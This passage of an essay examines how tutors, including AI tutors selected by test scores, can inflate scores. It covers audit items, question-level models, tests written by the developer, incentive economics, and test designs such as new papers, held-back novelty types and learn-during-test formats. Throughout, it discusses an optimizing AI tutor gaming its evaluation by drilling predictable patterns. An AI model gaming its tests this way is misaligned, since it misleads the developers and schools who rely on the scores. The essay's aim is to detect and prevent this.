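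Another bias could have worked in the opposite direction. The researchers measured the gap in percentage points, and harder questions lower an average pupil's score by more points than a top pupil's. Suppose nobody has prepared for the test and the audit items are harder than the usual questions. A top pupil might get 98% of the usual questions right and 95% of the audit items, a gap of 3 points. Under the same model of difficulty, an average pupil who gets 73% of the usual questions right would get 50% of the audit items, a gap of 23. The analysis adjusted for pupils' backgrounds and schools but not for their general level, and few pupils just below the line are top scorers. The result was clearest in fourth grade, where the audit items were in fact harder than the usual questions.

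The results changed little when Koretz and colleagues also included pupils up to two points above the line. Teachers who can't predict exactly who will fall short might prepare these pupils too, but pupils at that level would have a large gap even without preparation. So the pilots found the pattern that test preparation should produce, but they don't rule out other causes. They were also not designed to measure how large New York's inflation was.

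### Which questions account for the gain?

Even without audit items, marks for each question provide information that the total doesn't. Two tutors could each raise the average score on a 20-question test by 10 percentage points, the first by raising the success rate on every question by 10 points, and the second by raising it by 50 points on four questions and not at all on the remaining 16. The second tutor looks much more like one that drilled students on a few templates.

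Statisticians can estimate a separate effect for each question with a model of this kind:

**log-odds of a right answer = student's level − question's difficulty + tutored × (average effect + question's own deviation)**

Here "tutored" is 1 for students who had the tutor and 0 for the others. Each question's deviation is how much more or less the tutor helped with that question than on average. The estimated effects would differ between questions by chance alone. With 500 students per group and a question that half of them get right, the estimate for that question would typically be off by about three percentage points. The model therefore estimates how much the effects vary beyond what chance would produce.

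Joshua Gilbert, James Kim and Luke Miratrix (2023) applied such a model to an online reading test taken by about 8,000 third-graders in a trial of lessons meant to promote transfer. The average effect was indistinguishable from zero, but the lessons had affected performance on some individual questions. Gilbert and other colleagues later applied the method to 75 datasets from 48 randomized trials in education, economics and health, and again found that effects varied between questions in ways that single scores did not show.

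The method also shows how far a result might generalize to new questions. In the example, the second tutor's effect varies across questions with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the 20 questions were a random sample from a large pool, the average effect in the pool could easily be four or five points above or below 10, no matter how many students took part. For the first tutor, this sampling error would be close to zero.

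Real learning can also produce uneven effects, since good lessons on fractions will help most with questions about fractions. Researchers learn more if they also record how predictable each question was, for example by counting how often its topic appeared in past exams. Inflation is more likely when a tutor's effects are concentrated on the predictable questions than when they are merely uneven. Jennings and Bearak's finding about often-tested standards came from a version of this check, but without a randomly chosen comparison group.

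Similar gains on every question don't rule out inflation either. If all 20 questions come from a few templates and the tutor has drilled every one of them, students will improve evenly across the test. The model's results generalize only to questions like those on the test, and students may not have improved on the kinds of question it leaves out. To check those, researchers still need audit items or a second test.

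### Tests written by the people who built the program

The evidence closest to AI tutors comes from intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of program that follows a student's work on a problem and gives hints and feedback. James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher (2016) reviewed 50 controlled evaluations of these systems and found a median benefit over conventional teaching of 0.66 standard deviations, which is large for education.

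The average benefit depended heavily on the test. It was 0.73 standard deviations on tests written locally, typically for the evaluation itself, and 0.13 on standardized tests. The larger benefit would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 77th, and the smaller one only to the 55th.

A larger gain on a local test than on a standardized one is not necessarily inflation, because a tutor that teaches honestly would also do better on the local test. Suppose a program teaches only linear equations and raises students' success on them by 20 points. Scores on a local test made up entirely of equations rise by 20 points. A standardized test covers the whole year's mathematics, and if equations make up a fifth of it, scores rise by 4 points. The 20-point gain is accurate as a measure of improvement in equations, but if the developer presents it as improvement in mathematics as a whole,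 16 of those points are inflated.

This kind of dilution could explain Kulik and Fletcher's whole result. The standardized benefit is about 18% of the local one, as we would expect if the programs taught roughly 18% of what the standardized tests covered and scores on both kinds of test were about equally spread out. Inflation could also explain part of the result, and we can't tell from the two averages alone how much each contributed.

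A third test could. Imagine that someone unconnected with the program writes a test of linear equations, using wordings and problem types that the developer didn't choose:

| Test | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- |
| The developer's test of equations | 20 |
| An independent test of equations | 14 |
| An independent test of the year's mathematics, one fifth of it equations | 2.8 |

The fall from 20 to 14 is inflation even by the standard of the developer's narrow claim. The further fall to 2.8 happens because the program taught only a fifth of the subject, which buyers should know about but shouldn't regard as deceptive.

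The gap between kinds of test also appears outside tutoring programmes. Alan Cheung and Robert Slavin (2016) examined 645 studies of educational programmes and found average effects of about 0.40 standard deviations on tests made by the studies' own researchers and 0.20 on independent tests. The two averages come mostly from different studies, and small trials also tend to report larger effects, so the type of test may not explain the whole difference.

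Betsy Wolf and Erica Harbatkin (2023) used studies reviewed by the What Works Clearinghouse to compare tests made by people who might have a stake in the programme with tests made by others. Effects were larger on the first kind, even after Wolf and Harbatkin adjusted for the quality of the studies and the characteristics of the programmes. The Clearinghouse already rejects tests that match a programme too closely, so the most blatant cases were probably missing. They concluded that the two kinds of test measure abilities that overlap only slightly. A difference in what the tests cover would explain this at least as well as inflated scores would.

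None of these estimates applies directly to a delayed far-transfer test. Few of the tests behind them were given after a planned delay, and even fewer measured far transfer. Delay and far transfer should both reduce inflation, but an optimizing tutor can learn more about a test's recurring patterns than those teachers could.

To estimate how much AI tutors inflate scores, researchers would need to give tutored and untutored students both the targeted test and a set of audit items some weeks after the lessons. The trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues in Tennessee comes closest, because its questions on a topic students had not practised worked rather like content audit items. But one topic is a very small sample of mathematics.

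## Which test designs leave a tutor least to gain from these routes?

Audit items measure score inflation, but the tutor still earns the same reward for causing it. A more direct remedy is to change the test so that preparing for it means learning the subject.

*Learned helplessness about “teaching to the test”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that people rarely suggest this. In its example, a department of education tests the multiplication table up to 10 × 10 with two fixed questions, which is the same flaw as in Popham's vocabulary test. The obvious fix is to draw the questions at random from all 100 in the table.

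Random draws cause trouble of their own. Some year the test will consist of 1 × 1 and 1 × 2, and pupils from other years will call it unfair. If the department leaves out multiplication by one, teachers will eventually stop teaching it. The post therefore proposes sorting the problems by difficulty and asking a fixed number of each kind:

| Kind of problem | Share of the multiplication table | Questions on the test | Share of the marks |
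| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial (one of the numbers is 1) | 19% | 1 | 17% |
| Easy (one of the numbers is 2 or 10, or the result is at most 10) | 33% | 1 | 17% |
| Medium (at least one number is below 6) | 32% | 2 | 33% |
| Hard (the rest) | 16% | 2 | 33% |

This design is fairer between years, but it lets a tutor target the hard problems, which carry a third of the marks. They require only ten facts, since 6 × 7 and 7 × 6 have the same answer. A pupil who learns those ten gains 33 points on the test but would gain only 16 on a test of the whole multiplication table, so 17 of the 33 points are inflation.

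The department could remove the inflation by weighting each kind by its share of the table. One easy question would then decide a third of a pupil's mark, so the score would be less reliable unless the test were longer. A longer test would also cost more. One commenter suggests that tests have time limits mainly because rooms and supervisors are expensive. Another points out that testing conversational Spanish properly would take a skilled examiner and a separate session with each student.

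### Why tests repeat themselves

Schools and governments also want to know whether this year's pupils did better than last year's, but they can't find out by comparing scores on two unrelated tests. Neal (2013), in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System to Pursue Two Objectives*, gives the example of fifth-graders in Chicago. If the 2012 fifth-graders score higher than the 2011 fifth-graders did on a test with no questions in common, they may know more mathematics, or the 2012 test may be easier.

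Test makers therefore need some questions whose difficulty they already know. They try questions out on other pupils beforehand, or they repeat some from the year before. The repeated questions often make up 20% or more of the test and, according to a standard handbook, should be a small version of the whole test. This improves the comparison between years, but it also makes an old test a better guide to the next one.

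Formats repeat for a related reason. Test makers prefer questions that give consistent results in trials. Stronger pupils should always be more likely than weaker ones to get a question right, and the questions should fall in the same order of difficulty for everyone. A writer who finds a format that meets these criteria has good reason to reuse it, and written guidelines lead other writers to phrase questions the same way.

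Neal accepts all of this for tests that nobody has a stake in. When the stakes are high, he expects secrecy to fail, because people can work out the guidelines from past papers.

Neal's main example is the exam for American accountants. The pass rate on its regulation section rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the content and format stayed roughly constant. In 2011 the computer format changed but the content did not, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth, then partly recovered in 2012. He infers that preparation companies had learned the old format and had to start again with the new one.

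Some well-prepared candidates may also have hurried to take the exam before the change, which would exaggerate the fall but can't easily explain the five-year rise before it. A general improvement in accounting courses might explain the rise but not the fall, so Neal's explanation fits the whole pattern better than either alternative.

### Paying for what the test measures

Economists have mostly studied this problem as a question of how to pay teachers. Their models also apply to a tutor if we replace pay with selection by scores.

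*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. In its model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. Suppose a teacher works 30 hours a week and doesn't mind how she spends them. If each hour on tested skills adds £10 to her pay and other hours add nothing, she will spend all 30 on tested skills. She would do the same if the bonus were £1.

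With no bonus, she has no financial reason to neglect the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, in which case a fixed wage can be the better choice. They see it as an advantage of their model that it can explain fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives. In his Nobel lecture, Holmstrom (2018) still advises that it is typically best to avoid strong incentives. His example is the bank Wells Fargo, where powerful bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts.

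Not selecting a tutor by its scores is the equivalent of paying a worker a fixed wage. A developer could instead write the tutor's instructions with teachers, as Bastani and colleagues did for GPT Tutor, and use tests only to check that it works. But the developer would then miss real improvements that only selection would have found. A compromise is to select by scores among tutors that meet other requirements, like EDUARDO's pass-or-fail conditions.

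### When announcing the questions is better

Keeping test questions secret can backfire. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing with policing a road. If there are few patrols and nobody knows where they are, drivers may decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter and speed everywhere. If the police announce which stretch they patrol, drivers at least slow down there.

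The same reasoning applies to a student who learns a topic only if the expected reward exceeds the effort. Suppose a course has 20 topics, five of them are on the test, and knowing a tested topic is worth eight hours of effort to her. If she doesn't know which five will be tested, each topic has a one-in-four chance of appearing, so learning it is worth an expected two hours of effort.

| Hours needed per topic | Topics learned if the five are secret | Topics learned if the five are announced |
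| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20 | 5 |
| Three | 0 | 5 |

Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to students who find learning costly. Secrecy works better for students who learn easily.

Keeping the content of a far-transfer test secret won't make an optimizing tutor stop teaching, but it might make students give up. There is a stronger case for announcing the test's topics than its novelty types. A student who knows that percentages will come up still has to learn percentages, but if she also knows that the test will add irrelevant numbers, her tutor can drill her to cross them out.

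### Rewarding rank

In *Pay for Percentile*, Barlevy and Neal (2011) look for a reward that doesn't need comparable scores, in order to prevent the kind of coaching other researchers had documented. In two districts, teachers had replaced writing assignments with exercises in finding mistakes in prepared passages. In Arizona, some teachers set only story problems in the format of one test.

Their scheme has four steps:

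1. At the start of the year, the authority groups each student with others who have the same starting level and similar classrooms.
2. At the end of the year, all of them take the same test.
3. Each student gets a percentile, the share of her group that she equalled or beat.
4. Each teacher gets a base salary plus a bonus proportional to the sum of her students' percentiles.

Only the order of the scores matters, so the authority never has to compare scores from different years and can use entirely new questions in a new format each year.

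A percentile is in effect the share of head-to-head contests that the student wins against her group. To set the bonus, Barlevy and Neal use

**bonus for winning every contest = R ÷ h**

where R is the value to society of one more hour of teaching and h is how much that hour raises the chance of winning a contest between equally well-taught students. If an hour is worth £20 and raises the chance by half a percentage point, the bonus is £20 ÷ 0.005 = £4,000. An extra hour then earns the teacher 0.5% of £4,000, or £20, which is exactly what it is worth to society.

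The result holds only if luck plays a large enough part in the scores and teachers don't know that they are better or worse than their rivals. If they do know, they put in less effort than they should, although a higher bonus may help. Barlevy and Neal also point out that their scheme doesn't address cheating or skills that tests can't rank.

*Pay by Design*, a randomized trial in western China, found that teachers under this scheme outperformed those under two simpler ones, one based on average scores and the other on average gains over the year. This is evidence that teachers can respond to a fairly complicated reward, but it is weaker evidence against coaching, because the trial compared teachers by exam scores, which coaching can also raise.

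Rewarding rank allows new tests but doesn't guarantee they will be unpredictable. It can also hide coaching that everyone does. Education Next describes a case in which every school spends three weeks on test preparation. The ranking of schools may stay accurate, but students still lose three weeks of lessons.

A developer can adopt the useful part of this scheme without paying anyone by percentile. To choose between two versions of a tutor, the developer can randomly assign students to them and give both groups the same test paper. The developer only needs to know which group did better, so the next comparison can use a completely different paper. This removes the main reason for repeating questions, and the developer gives up little. If I could make only one change to the test, I would make this one, provided the new papers vary in topic and type of novelty, not just wording.

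### Separate tests for separate purposes

A school that uses such a tutor may still want to know whether its students are doing better than last year's. Neal proposes two tests. One repeats enough questions to track achievement over time and has no stakes. The other changes as much as possible each time and is used to decide rewards.

How much a test changes from year to year depends on how people write its questions. The economist Eric Hanushek had proposed building a large, varied bank of questions and drawing each year's test from it at random. Neal thinks this would fail if question writers followed the usual guidelines and kept only questions that performed well in trials, because coaches would work out the guidelines. He prefers to let writers experiment with formats and to ban trials.

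Some questions that haven't been tried out will be bad, which makes each student's score less reliable. Neal argues that this matters less when a reward depends on many students. If using untried questions raised the standard deviation of scores from 16 points to 24, a developer would need about 2,260 students per group instead of 1,000 to detect a two-point difference between tutors. A large company could afford that, but a university research team might not be able to.

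Using the rougher test for students' own grades would be unfair, since a badly worded question could keep someone out of university. The stable test suits grades better, but only if the developer doesn't also use it to select tutors. That separation may be hard to maintain. If schools buy whichever tutor has the best results on the stable test, developers will have a reason to optimize for it, whatever its official purpose.

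### Holding back one kind of novelty

A test can also contain questions that don't count toward the tutor's reward. Suppose again that a domain has 20 equally important novelty types, and that before tutoring, students solve 30% of the questions of each type. The designers know how to write good questions for five of the types. To choose which tutor to keep, they use four of these in the tests and hold back the fifth.

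| Tutor | Success on the four rewarded types | Success on the held-back type | Success across all 20 types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Drills the four rewarded types | 70% | 30% | 38% |
| Drills all five | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Teaches students to see the structure | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The tutor that drills four types beats the one that teaches structure by 20 points on the rewarded score. But its students do no better than untutored ones on the held-back score, which tests a type they haven't practised. If that type is typical of the 16 that the rewarded tests leave out, the designers can estimate these students' success rate across the domain as (4 × 70 + 16 × 30) ÷ 20 = 38%.

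The same estimate gives 70% for the tutor that drills all five types, when the true figure is 40%. This can happen even if nobody leaks the questions. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a tutor, of which 94 drill only the four rewarded types, five happen to drill the held-back type too, and one teaches structure.

If the school checks one version at random, the held-back score has a 5% chance of misleading it. But if the developer tries versions in random order until one does well on the held-back type, the developer will always find one, and five times out of six it will be a tutor that drills.

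The school can prevent this by using each held-back type for only one decision, then moving it to the rewarded tests and holding back another. With only five types, it would soon run out, and designers would have to keep inventing new ones, which is slow and therefore expensive.

A single held-back type may also be unrepresentative. If a tutor had drilled half of the 16 types outside the rewarded tests, the score on the held-back type would be 70% if it was drilled and 30% if it wasn't, while the average over all 16 would be 50%. Designers with more types available can give each student a different one. This takes no extra time and estimates the tutor's average more accurately, but the questions then vary in difficulty between students, so they shouldn't count toward grades.

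### Letting students learn during the test

John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz objected in 1999 that ordinary transfer tests give students nothing to learn from while they work. Outside school, people who face an unfamiliar problem can usually look something up or try something and see what happens. Bransford and Schwartz proposed testing how well earlier lessons had prepared students to learn something new, which they called preparation for future learning.

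Schwartz and Taylor Martin tried this in 2004 with ninth-graders who were learning statistics. One task was to compare performances measured on different scales, such as results in two sports. Some students tried to invent a method themselves, while others learned a method and practised it. Half of each group then took a test that included a worked example of the standard calculation, and the other half took the test without it. Later in the test, everyone was given a new problem that the calculation would solve.

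Without the worked example, students who had tried to invent a method did about as well on the new problem as students who had practised one. With it, about 60% of the students who had tried to invent a method solved the problem, roughly twice the share in the other group. The two lessons would have looked equally effective on an ordinary transfer test, so selecting a tutor by such a test would not have favoured one that lets students struggle with a problem before explaining it.

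A tutor could still prepare students for this kind of test. If the new material is always a worked example, students can learn to look for one, copy its steps and change the numbers, which is a useful habit but doesn't require understanding the example. The tutor could also teach the "new" calculation in advance, leaving students nothing to learn during the test.

Comparing students who got the worked example with students who didn't would reveal advance teaching, because both groups would do well if the tutor had taught the material beforehand. But the developer shouldn't reward the tutor for the difference between the groups' scores, because a tutor could increase it by making sure its students knew nothing before the test. It is safer to reward the tutor for the scores of students who got the example and use the other group's scores only as a check.

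These tests need extra time for reading and learning, and the check needs a second group of students. The tests may also disadvantage students who read slowly, even if they are good at the subject. Designers can reduce this disadvantage by using a short demonstration instead of a text. Varying the form of the new material also makes it harder to prepare for.

### Changing who writes the test

A tutor that has learned one test designer's habits gains less when a different designer writes the next test. Suppose a tutor has drilled students on the four types of novelty that one designer uses, raising their success rate on them from 30% to 70%. If the next designer keeps only one of those types and replaces the other three, the gain falls from 40 points to 10.

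A tutor selected over many rounds could eventually learn the habits of every designer in the pool. This matters less when the designers together cover more of the domain. If five designers each used four types and shared none, they would cover all 20, and a tutor that prepared students for all of them would have covered the whole domain. Real designers' choices overlap, so they would cover fewer types, especially if they follow the same guide or use the same language model.

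The designers should also be independent of the developer, which costs money. According to IES's *Developing More Effective Test-Based Accountability by Improving Validity Under High-Stakes Conditions* (2011), the project behind New York's audit items received $1,564,713 over five years. A single set of questions should cost well under that, because the money also paid for research on tests in three states. Rotating designers also makes comparisons between tests less reliable, since a change in scores may reflect a change of designer. Developers can avoid this problem by comparing versions of a tutor only on the same test.

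Universities may also reject a more secure exam for reasons other than money. The LessWrong post describes a university's entrance exams, which its author once organized and which took several days. Candidates on later days used to buy answers from people who had already sat the exam. The author had teachers write more questions and used a program to assemble four new versions each day, with printed answer strips that made marking quicker than before. The next year the university went back to the old system. The author suspects, without proof, that senior staff had been selling the answers.

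New versions of a test protect against both leaks and coaching, so the case for them doesn't depend on which causes more score inflation. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, in which Phelps blames inflation on lax security whether the stakes are high or low, supports changing the questions as much as the research on coaching does.

### Limiting what the tutor learns

To stop a matched pre-test from guiding the tutor, as it could in StudentBench, researchers can give the tutor results from a separate diagnostic test that covers the whole course and is written by people who haven't seen the final test. Withholding the student's record is simpler but worse, because a tutor that knows nothing about a student's mistakes will waste time on things she can already do.

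Developers can also withhold the marks for individual questions. A tutor can still find the heavily tested topics from total scores, as in the 20-topic course, but it needs far more students, so withholding the marks slows a tutor with few students much more than one with millions.

Giving the developer only a total score also hides information that would improve honest teaching. If students do badly on fractions because the explanation is confusing, the total won't show where the problem is. An independent evaluator could keep the marks private and give the developer details only for questions that won't count again. When every test is new, old marks reveal less about the next one, so the evaluator can release more of them.

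### When the test itself is practice

Even the control group in StudentBench improved by 7.8 points between its two tests. Developers who test students repeatedly need to separate this kind of improvement from what the tutor adds. A control group is not always enough, because a tutor may make better use of a pre-test than students can on their own.

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, discusses a similar problem in studying whether AI fact-checking tools leave people better at judging claims later without help. Trattner recommends using different claims at each stage and rotating them between participants, so that no stage always gets the easier ones. Trattner also suggests giving an intermediate test to only some people in every group, chosen at random, to separate out the test's own effect.

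Applied to a tutor and a pre-test, this gives four groups. Their average scores on a delayed test might look like this:

| | No pre-test | Pre-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No tutor | 40% | 46% |
| Tutor | 50% | 62% |

The tutor adds 10 points without the pre-test and 16 with it. The extra six points may come from lessons aimed at the pre-test's topics or from better knowledge of what each student needs. Audit items on other topics could help distinguish these explanations.

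A trial needs four times as many students to estimate those extra points as precisely as the tutor's overall effect, because the comparison involves four smaller groups instead of two larger ones. A trial that needs 2,720 students to detect a two-point effect of the tutor would need about 10,900 to detect a two-point difference between the tutor's effects with and without the pre-test.

Later follow-ups raise the same issue, because a student who takes one test after a week and another after three months has had extra practice by the second. Trattner treats the second result as measuring something different from the result of a student who takes only the later test. Testing different students on each date avoids the problem, but some won't come back. If 80% do, a developer who needs 1,360 results per group on each date has to recruit 1,700 students for each, or 10,200 in total for two groups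 and three dates.
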